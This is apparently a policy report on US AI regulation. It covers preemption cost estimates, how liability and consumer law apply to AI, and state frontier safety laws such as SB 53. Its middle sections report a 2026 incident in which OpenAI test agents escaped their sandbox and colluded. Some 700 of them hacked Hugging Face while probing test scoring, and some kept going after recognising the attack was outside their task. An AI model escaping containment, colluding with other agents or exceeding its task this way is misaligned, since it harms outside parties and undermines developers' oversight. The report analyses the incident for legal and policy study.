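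Wagener counts 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, in 40 states. He argues that each state could pass two or three more a year until conflicting rules slow AI "to a crawl". But his source was last updated on 10 July 2025, before California, New York or Illinois had enacted its frontier safety law, so the 131 exclude all three. A count of laws also gives little idea of their cost, because a law that imposes many duties counts the same as one that requires a single notice.

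Of the $600 billion, $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener took official projections of American GDP, raised them gradually until they were 1.5% higher in 2035, and assumed that the government would collect 17.3% of the difference. The 1.5% comes from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Knowledge at Wharton reports that this is the group's forecast of the growth that AI will bring, but CCIA uses it as the growth that overriding state laws will bring.

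CCIA's calculation is therefore right only if, without federal preemption, AI would add nothing to GDP for ten years. Wagener himself claims only that adoption "would likely slow significantly". If state laws reduced the gain by a tenth, the revenue at stake would be $56 billion, and if they reduced it by a hundredth, less than $6 billion. Even these figures may be too high, because Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) describes a Yale model in which federal revenue in 2030 hardly changes if AI raises growth only slowly.

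The remaining $39 billion would come from cheaper government contracts. Wagener assumes that AI makes its users 15% more productive and that preemption would increase adoption by 20%, which he multiplies to get a 3% saving on $1.3 trillion of professional services. This calculation works only if adoption rises by 20 percentage points. If half of contractors' staff would use AI anyway, a 20% increase in users adds only 10 percentage points, and the saving halves. He gives no evidence for the 20%, and he assumes that contractors would pass all their savings on to the government.

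Six months earlier, Wagener had put the total at $269 billion in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025).

| | May 2025 estimate | November 2025 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain for workers who use AI | 25% | 15% |
| Increase in adoption from preemption | 20% | 20% |
| Savings on contracts | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Extra GDP over ten years | $1.2 trillion | $3.2 trillion |
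| Extra federal revenue | $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total | $269 billion | $600 billion |

The total more than doubled even though the later version assumes smaller productivity gains and slower growth. In May, Wagener added the same $120 billion of output every year. In November, he let the gains build up, so each year's extra output was larger than the last. If he had done that in May, the extra revenue would have been roughly $1.1 trillion. Neither version subtracts anything for the harm that state laws might prevent.

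### Rules that pay for themselves

Some rules save far more than they cost. In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (2015), a study for the American road safety agency, Charles Kahane estimated that seat belts, airbags and similar technologies saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012. At $10 million a life, the benefit is about $6 trillion. Not all of it is due to regulation, since manufacturers had installed some of these features before the government required them.

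Evidence that rules encourage innovation is more mixed. Aghion and colleagues describe research by Viral Acharya and co-authors, who found more innovation in American states that made it harder to dismiss workers. This may be because employees put more into new ideas when an employer can't threaten to fire them and keep the gains. But David Autor and co-authors studied the same state laws and found that productivity and employment fell.

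Trust could also make people more willing to buy a regulated product. Narayanan and Kapoor's drone example fits this idea, but the law required owners to register their drones, so some of the rise in registrations may reflect existing owners complying. Some of the GDPR research that Janßen and colleagues cite found that companies' remaining customers became more valuable, which offset the loss of others. This shows that companies adapted to the rule, but not that customers trusted them more.

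### Applying the findings to frontier developers

The GDPR applied to nearly every company online, including app developers who earned so little that a few days of paperwork could make them quit. Having to publish a safety plan won't make a frontier developer abandon a model that earns billions. The GDPR figures are therefore a poor guide to how existing frontier developers would respond, but they are more relevant to new ones. Investors disliked uncertainty about the GDPR, and they might also avoid a company that is about to come under an untested AI law. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, losing one potential competitor would matter much more than losing one app.

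Costs can also spread to companies that a law doesn't cover. Jia told INFORMS that many ventures rely on larger platforms to guide their compliance, which could raise the ventures' costs. Thousands of businesses build products on a few frontier models, and if a regulator delayed one of those models, the businesses that depend on it would have to wait too.

As a hypothetical example, if a frontier law required 200 extra staff at $500,000 each a year, they would cost $300 million over three years. That is 3% of the $10 billion in AI spending that helps qualify a developer as "very large" under the FRONTIER Act, but 30% of the $1 billion that helps qualify one as "large". Such fixed costs are the best argument for giving smaller developers lighter duties.

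Delaying a release could cost a company more than the staff it needs for compliance. If a company expects a new model to bring in $20 billion a year, holding it back for six weeks postpones about $2.3 billion of revenue, although customers may keep paying for the old model in the meantime. Studies of the GDPR and the French employment rules are a better guide to the cost of disclosure and audits than to the cost of licensing, because those rules didn't make companies wait for official permission before selling a product.

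## General law that already applies: liability, consumer protection and computer crime

People who favour light-touch regulation often point out that AI companies must already obey general law. A developer that injures someone, deceives its customers or breaks into a computer can be sued or prosecuted under laws that long predate frontier models. How well those laws work became a practical question in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems.

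### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI ran the test internally to measure how well two of its models could hack, the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release. It had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities and was relying on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to contain them. Agents reached the internet on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of the infrastructure that runs Hugging Face's service. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test.

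OpenAI also let three outside researchers, two of them from the AI evaluation organisation METR, spend six days on its premises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Some took part even after identifying the attack as outside their task. OpenAI chose which dates the researchers could examine and could redact anything that wasn't public, but the researchers say they flagged every redaction that mattered to their conclusions.

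The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials for its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said they accessed no customer content except five datasets apparently linked to hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents also misused a customer's account at a second company and a customer's application at a third.

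Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI says one of its own security alerts led it to investigate on 19 July, and that it made the connection to the break-in and informed Hugging Face the next day, then told the public on 21 July. California has since sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* instead states that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack.

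### Computer crime requires intent

The main American statute on hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. To prove its most common offence, a prosecutor must show that the defendant obtained information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or going beyond the access they had. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents had no authorization and obtained a lot of information, but intent would be hard to prove. A court can't convict an AI model, so a prosecutor would have to show that OpenAI itself had the intent, which a company can form only through its staff. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI calls the attack evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

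OpenAI published some of the agents' reasoning, in which one agent noted that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized". If a human employee had written this, it would be strong evidence of intent, but American law has no settled way to attribute a model's reasoning to the company that trained it.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. That alone wouldn't clear OpenAI, because a curious hacker who means no harm can still commit the offence. A prosecutor would need to find a person who meant the access to happen, or who thought it very likely and deliberately avoided finding out. OpenAI's staff knew by early July that agents had taken over one of its internal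 systems. But a company may let its agents attack its own computers, and knowing about those attacks doesn't mean that staff expected an attack on somebody else's. A developer that ran the same test today with the same weak controls would find it harder to claim that it hadn't expected such an attack.

Victims can also sue under the Act if they meet conditions such as losing at least $5,000 within a year. They must still prove that the access was intentional, and the Act expressly bars claims for negligent software design. Hugging Face would therefore have to seek compensation another way if OpenAI had only been careless.

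### Negligence and the problem of economic loss

To win a negligence claim, the claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty to take care, breached it by acting less carefully than a reasonable person would, and by that breach caused a loss for which the law allows compensation. The claimant doesn't have to prove intent.

Under Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula, a defendant breaches its duty of care if it fails to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a leaky sandbox has a 5% chance of causing $10 million of damage. The expected damage is $500,000, so a developer that refuses to spend $200,000 on better monitoring breaches its duty.

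OpenAI's own findings suggest that fairly easy precautions were available. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the models could become more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. An automated reviewer that the company already used in its products would also have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. OpenAI could reply that a test with every safeguard on can't measure what a model is capable of, which is a good defence for removing instructions that restrain the model but a weaker one for not monitoring it.

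A claimant must also show that this kind of harm was foreseeable, but generally not the exact route the agents would take. OpenAI blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", and the agents did exploit flaws that nobody had known about. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. In late May an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June staff investigated an alert about the hacking test and let the test continue. On 5 July they found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal system, and cyber tests resumed two days later. OpenAI says the leaders who handled that incident didn't realise how significant the agents' messages were. That may not help it much in court, since a company can be negligent by failing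 to pass warnings to the people who need them.

Causation is less clear, because the agents also relied on other people's mistakes. Hugging Face's software had two security flaws, and some of its users had left their credentials exposed on the internet. California courts divide damages according to fault. If Hugging Face had lost $2 million and a jury held it 25% responsible, it could recover $1.5 million. The case is otherwise easier than most, because no human attacker came between OpenAI and Hugging Face. When a criminal uses a model to attack someone, the developer can argue that the criminal's free choice caused the harm.

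The greatest obstacle may be that American courts usually refuse to compensate purely economic loss, meaning lost money that doesn't result from an injury or from damage to the claimant's property. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, local businesses sued the gas company for lost income. The California Supreme Court ruled against them in 2019, worried that there would be no sensible place to limit liability, since the businesses' customers and suppliers had lost money too.

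Hugging Face's costs, such as staff time and replacing credentials, look mostly economic, and courts disagree about whether interfering with data counts as damage to property. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, so Hugging Face might be able to sue it for breach of contract instead, but most victims of a large cyberattack would have no contract with the developer. If an agent shut down a cloud provider, thousands of businesses might lose revenue without any damage to their own property, and the economic loss rule could prevent them from recovering any of it.

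### Product liability and whether software is a product

Product liability can make a seller pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the seller took reasonable care. The claimant must generally prove that the defendant sold or distributed a product, that it was defective when it left the defendant's hands, and that the defect injured someone or damaged other property. The defect may be in the product's manufacture, design or warnings. For design defects, courts in many states ask whether a safer design was feasible at a reasonable cost, which makes the test similar to negligence.

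American courts have not settled whether software is a product, a term they have traditionally limited to physical goods, not ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, because the information in a book is not a product. A chatbot's answers resemble the encyclopedia's text, but an app also has design features, such as age checks, that are more like machine parts. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida drew this distinction in a case about a teenager's death and let claims about the design of the Character.AI chatbot go ahead.

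Florida's attorney general relied on a similar theory in June 2026, when he sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. PPC Land (2026) reports that the claims include strict liability, negligence and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* calls the approach unusual and suggests that it could set a precedent for chatbots. Private claimants are trying it too. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes an anonymous plaintiff's lawsuit for design defect, failure to warn and negligence.

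These suits concern ChatGPT, which OpenAI supplies to the public. OpenAI never chose to release the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that a coalition of state attorneys general said OpenAI "released" the model, but the agents' escape from a test is not a sale. OpenAI did sell GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the version it tested, which had reduced safeguards. Product liability therefore fits the incident poorly, even if software counts as a product.

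### Unfair and deceptive practices

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent in either case, and it can act before a likely harm happens.

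The FTC has used these powers for years against companies with poor data security. But it usually can't fine a company for a first violation. It must obtain an order and then show that the company broke it. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away the agency's quickest way to get consumers' money back. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers, but an investigation can end without a case.

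States have similar laws, often with stronger penalties. At least eight states had already sued OpenAI when California filed its own suit, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Those states allege that ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice and has coached people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI responded in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

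A deception claim requires the company to have said something misleading, so a developer that promises careful testing takes on a legal risk that a rival that makes no such promise avoids. The agency can bring an unfairness claim without a misleading statement, but it must then prove that the practice is likely to do substantial harm.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 others whom the state may name later. His office announced the case in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), arguing that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments.

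California's first claim is under its Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped. It also says the agents' access to other companies' systems violated the law. A public prosecutor can win such a case without showing that any particular customer lost money, and the claim avoids both the intent requirement in computer-crime law and the rule on economic loss.

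The second claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with a right the public shares, such as clean air or open roads. In California, the interference must affect a community or a considerable number of people, and the harm must outweigh the conduct's social value. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing meets this standard because it endangers businesses, public institutions and internet users. The suit also raises the possibility of attacks on power grids and hospitals.

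The nuisance claim is the more uncertain of the two. The agents attacked a few companies, not a community, so California has to persuade the court that the risk of worse attacks interferes with public rights. Judges have disagreed about how far nuisance law extends. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of opioids, because it thought the state had extended nuisance law too far.

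Much of the dispute will be about what OpenAI could have expected. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure counts losses of control, not successful attacks, and may include cases in which an agent reached the internet and did nothing else. Still, OpenAI will struggle to describe the attack as a surprise, provided that most of these incidents happened before July or that staff knew of them at the time.

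OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told CBS News that California seemed to be targeting OpenAI alone for a problem that all the leading AI developers have found. He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to address it and would keep working with the attorney general. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) confirms that Anthropic and Meta have found their own systems hacking into places they shouldn't have. Pusateri's complaint about whom California chose to sue may be fair, but it is a weak defence to a charge of carelessness, because American courts have held since a 1932 case about tugboats without radios that a whole industry can be careless. No court has yet ruled on California's allegations.

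California wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay up to $2,500 per defendant for each violation. The total could depend heavily on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would come to $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If the court instead counted a million misled users, they would come to $5 billion. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, counting each of its misleading communications about pelvic implants as a separate violation.

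An injunction could matter more than the money. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. A judge would then impose safety rules on one company in advance and could punish it for disobeying them.

### Europe's new liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes clear that software, including AI systems, is a product, whether a customer downloads it or uses it over the internet. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs older ones. Member states must write the new rules into national law, so victims will sue in national courts. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a business.

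A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider the product's cybersecurity and its ability to keep learning after release. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. A court can also presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. These rules should help people who can't inspect a model and don't know how it was trained.

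The directive would still not have helped Hugging Face, because only natural persons can claim and OpenAI had not put its research model on the market. People can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data they don't use for work. A family could sue, for example, if its AI agent deleted its photographs. Developers can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed that defence. The defence could matter a great deal for models whose abilities surprise their developers.

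The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence claims easier. If a company had breached a duty of care and the breach had probably influenced its AI system's behavior, courts would have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output unless the company showed otherwise. Both businesses and consumers could have used the directive. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European company in Hugging Face's position must therefore rely on its own country's negligence law. These national laws vary widely, and some allow more recovery for economic loss than American law does.

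### Is general law enough?

The best evidence that general law suffices is how much it covered after July. California sued OpenAI without an AI statute, only four months after the attack. General law also covered an internal test of an unreleased model, without any argument about computing power or company size. Courts can adapt old principles to new facts, while a statute may go out of date. However, general laws differ considerably in the remedies they offer and in who can seek them.

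| Body of American law | Who can bring a case | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Federal prosecutors; victims with qualifying losses | Prison, fines, compensation |
| Negligence | Whoever suffered the loss | Compensation, and punitive damages for extreme conduct |
| Product liability | Injured people and owners of damaged property | The same |
| FTC Act | The FTC | Changes in practice; fines mainly for breaking an earlier order |
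| California's Unfair Competition Law | Public prosecutors; people who lost money | Changes in practice and repayment; penalties only in public cases |
| Public nuisance | Governments; people with a special injury of their own | An end to the nuisance, at the defendant's expense |

The main objection is that litigation is slow. A trial and appeals could last for years, and OpenAI will have replaced the models involved long before a final judgment. The threat of a lawsuit can change behaviour sooner, and OpenAI did halt work on the research model in July and tighten its controls. Yet California alleges that on 20 September another agent escaped from its sandbox during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours before staff intervened.

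Lawsuits also depend on somebody discovering the incident. Hugging Face might have identified OpenAI on its own, since its investigators had already found the name of one of OpenAI's servers. But other incidents may leave no trace that a victim would notice. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control by the time of the suit, but it admitted more than 80 to California's investigators. Bonta's office says the company still hasn't answered detailed questions about them. Subpoenas and court orders can force a company to hand over documents, but investigators usually need a reason to start looking.

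Liability can discourage disclosure. OpenAI admitted in August that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and California drew on the company's own reports for its suit. California's rules of evidence prevent a claimant from using safety improvements made after an accident to prove negligence, but they don't protect a frank account of what went wrong. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge a similar pressure on outside investigators. They worried that their report might discourage developers from inviting researchers in after serious incidents, and say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

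A court also can't collect more than a company owns, which is Shavell's "judgment proof" problem. The attack on Hugging Face didn't come close to that limit. The law professor Gabriel Weil suggested in 2024 that courts could use cases like this to deter much larger disasters, by awarding punitive damages when a developer causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The developer would then pay for the risk while it still had the money. But the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If Hugging Face had lost $5 million, punitive damages of nine times that would be $45 million, which is tiny compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars of damage a disaster could do. Weil's proposal would probably need legislators to change the rules on damages, or judges to make an exception for AI.

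An injunction doesn't depend on the size of past losses, so it could do more than damages to prevent a catastrophe. But a judge in San Francisco would have to decide how a frontier developer should build a sandbox, with no technical help except from experts hired by each side or appointed by the court. The order would also bind only OpenAI. Anthropic and Meta, whose systems have also broken into other computers, could carry on as before until somebody sued them.

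## State laws that require safety plans and incident reports

California learned of many of OpenAI's losses of control only by investigating the company. A disclosure law should give officials such information without an investigation. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one for frontier developers. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the other two laws take effect on 1 January 2027. All three use the same core template (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), so SB 53 is a good guide to the others.

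### From a published plan to a penalty

SB 53 first requires large frontier developers, and only them, to write a frontier AI framework and publish it on their websites. In all three states, large frontier developers are those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects that the framework must cover. These include how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it guards unreleased weights against theft, and how it manages the risks of models that only its own staff use.

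The company must then follow its framework. This turns a voluntary plan into a legal duty, but the company still chooses how demanding the duty is. Suppose one developer promises never to release a model that could help a novice make a nerve agent, and another promises only that a senior manager will review the test results. If both release such a model after a review, only the first has broken the law. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 gives no official the power to reject the justification.

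The developer must publish a transparency report on or before the day it releases a new frontier model. Developers of any size must give basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. Developers can put this information in the system card, a long technical document they commonly publish with each model, instead of writing a separate report. They can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must say what kind of information they removed and why.

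Developers do not need to produce a transparency report for a model they use only internally. Instead, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The office keeps these summaries confidential. Developers of any size must also report critical safety incidents to the office, normally within 15 days of discovering them.

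SB 53 protects employees who report that their company is breaking the law or creating a catastrophic risk that endangers the public, but only if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who came across a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, but not to a journalist. If a protected employee shows that speaking up contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also let protected employees report concerns anonymously within the company.

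Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. A false statement is not a violation if the developer made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but this penalty doesn't apply to them. For a developer that barely qualifies as large, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, SB 53 has no rule that each day of a breach counts as a new violation.

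The attorney general also has to find out that a company has broken its promises. According to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state must depend on media reports, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. If a developer quietly skipped a test it had promised to run, the state might never learn of it unless an employee came forward.

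### How the three states differ

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026. This version is closer to SB 53 than the original was, but *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes parts of it as a marked departure from SB 53, including its much shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models.

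| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Framework and model reports | Yes | Yes, and the framework must go into detail | Yes, and risk summaries must be machine-readable |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
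| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Main enforcement features | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one | Yearly independent audits from 2028 |

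The difference in deadlines is larger than it looks in the table, because the two periods start at different points. California's 15 days run from the discovery of an incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours can begin as soon as the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't gain time by delaying its formal conclusion.

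New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. This resembles a licence, but companies have to list their names, addresses, main owners and contacts rather than prove that their models are safe. A company that doesn't file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. Large developers will share the cost of running the new office, so its budget should depend less on the state's finances. The office can also write rules, which could make New York's requirements more specific without a new statute. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the legislature dropped whistleblower protections and audits from the final version.

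Illinois gives companies longer to prepare. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that first passed the state Senate, doesn't require companies to publish frameworks until 2028. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* lists deadlines for incident reports that match New York's.

A developer could probably write one framework for all three states and meet every ordinary deadline by reporting incidents within 72 hours. The three laws also let state agencies accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is roughly as strict as their own. If Congress passed such a rule, developers wouldn't necessarily have a fourth set of paperwork.

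### Why the attack on Hugging Face didn't count

California told reporters that the attack had not met SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article in the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The statute's wording supports the state, because SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident and the attack doesn't clearly fit any of them.

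Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights counts as a reportable incident if it results in death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents aren't known to have taken a frontier model's weights from Hugging Face, and nobody was injured.

Harm also counts if it results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The agents' conduct was of a kind this covers, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the attack fell far short of the thresholds in both the FRONTIER Act and SB 53, which are 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. California could argue that the risk of a much larger attack began to materialise when the agents broke in. On that reading, however, almost any small incident might qualify, and the injury conditions elsewhere in the definition would have little purpose.

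Loss of control of a frontier model is reportable under this clause only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but the clause does not cover the attack because the agents injured nobody. Property damage does not meet this requirement, although damage above $1 billion could make the event reportable as a catastrophe.

The clause on deception comes closest, because it requires no injury. It covers a frontier model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but breaking out of a sandbox doesn't necessarily involve deceiving the people who run it. California would need evidence that the agents had hidden their actions or misled OpenAI's monitors. The clause also excludes behavior during a test designed to elicit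 it. That exclusion might not apply, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. But the company could reply that getting past security was the whole purpose of the test.

The injury condition also weakens the 24-hour rule, which requires a developer to alert the authorities if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The rule applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. If an agent took over a hospital's computers but hadn't yet hurt anyone, its developer might have no duty to report it unless the agent had also used deception. New York and Illinois copied California's definition, so their laws have the same gap.

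SB 53 could still apply even if the attack was not a reportable incident. A large developer's framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model will get around oversight, and the state could seek a penalty if OpenAI broke a promise in its framework. In November, California based its claims on unfair competition and public nuisance instead.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, lists "loss of control of such model" as a critical safety incident without requiring that it cause injury. It also drops that condition for unauthorized access to weights. Developers would have 72 hours to report. If the takeover of an internal system that OpenAI's staff discovered on 5 July was a loss of control, a report would have been due by 8 July, three days before the agents began to compromise Hugging Face. The report alone wouldn't have stopped the tests. An official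 would have had to read it within days and see its importance, which OpenAI's own leaders failed to do.

A broad definition can also lead to too many reports of minor incidents. Neither SB 53 nor the House bill defines loss of control, so an agent that opened a website without permission might count. If OpenAI had reported each of its more than 80 losses of control, an official could easily have missed the few that mattered.

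### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

OpenAI has proposed a definition that falls between these two. On 21 August, a month after it disclosed the attack, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI would define a serious incident as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

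SB 53's reporting duty already covers models that a company hasn't released, and a report must state whether the incident involved internal use. Extending the law to models in training would not, then, have been enough to make the July attack reportable. OpenAI's new category of incident would have made it reportable, because the category requires no injury and describes the attack almost exactly. But the category might not cover the takeover that staff discovered on 5 July, because the system belonged to OpenAI, not a third party.

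The company had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, and some observers doubt its motives. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites the technology executive Darren Kimura, who said large companies may be able to absorb the cost of new rules more easily than their competitors. OpenAI says its new safeguards have required "substantial engineering work" and delayed its research at great cost, and an amendment would make rivals pay for similar measures.

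How much this would help OpenAI depends on which companies the new duties cover. If California applied them only to large developers, start-ups with less than $500 million in revenue would pay nothing. The duties would more plausibly help OpenAI against companies just above that line, which would have much less revenue than OpenAI to spread the cost over. But a self-interested proposal can still be good, since a rule for every developer would stop careless rivals from gaining an advantage.

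OpenAI made its request ten days before the legislature's deadline for passing most bills in 2026, and no amendment appears to have passed. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on 10 November, still lists fuller reporting of serious incidents as something California needs to achieve.

### What California gave up after SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had tried to pass a much stricter law the year before. His SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut a model down completely, to hire an outside auditor every year, and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. This ban would have set a minimum level of safety, though a vague one, whereas SB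 53 lets each company choose its own.

Eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of opposing the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost without considering whether people used them in risky settings. He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly described the new bill as "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch".

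SB 53 became even lighter as it moved through the legislature. One draft required annual third-party audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to another California State Assembly analysis. The enacted law does not require these audits. Late amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and took risk assessments for internal models out of public view, according to a California Legislature analysis.

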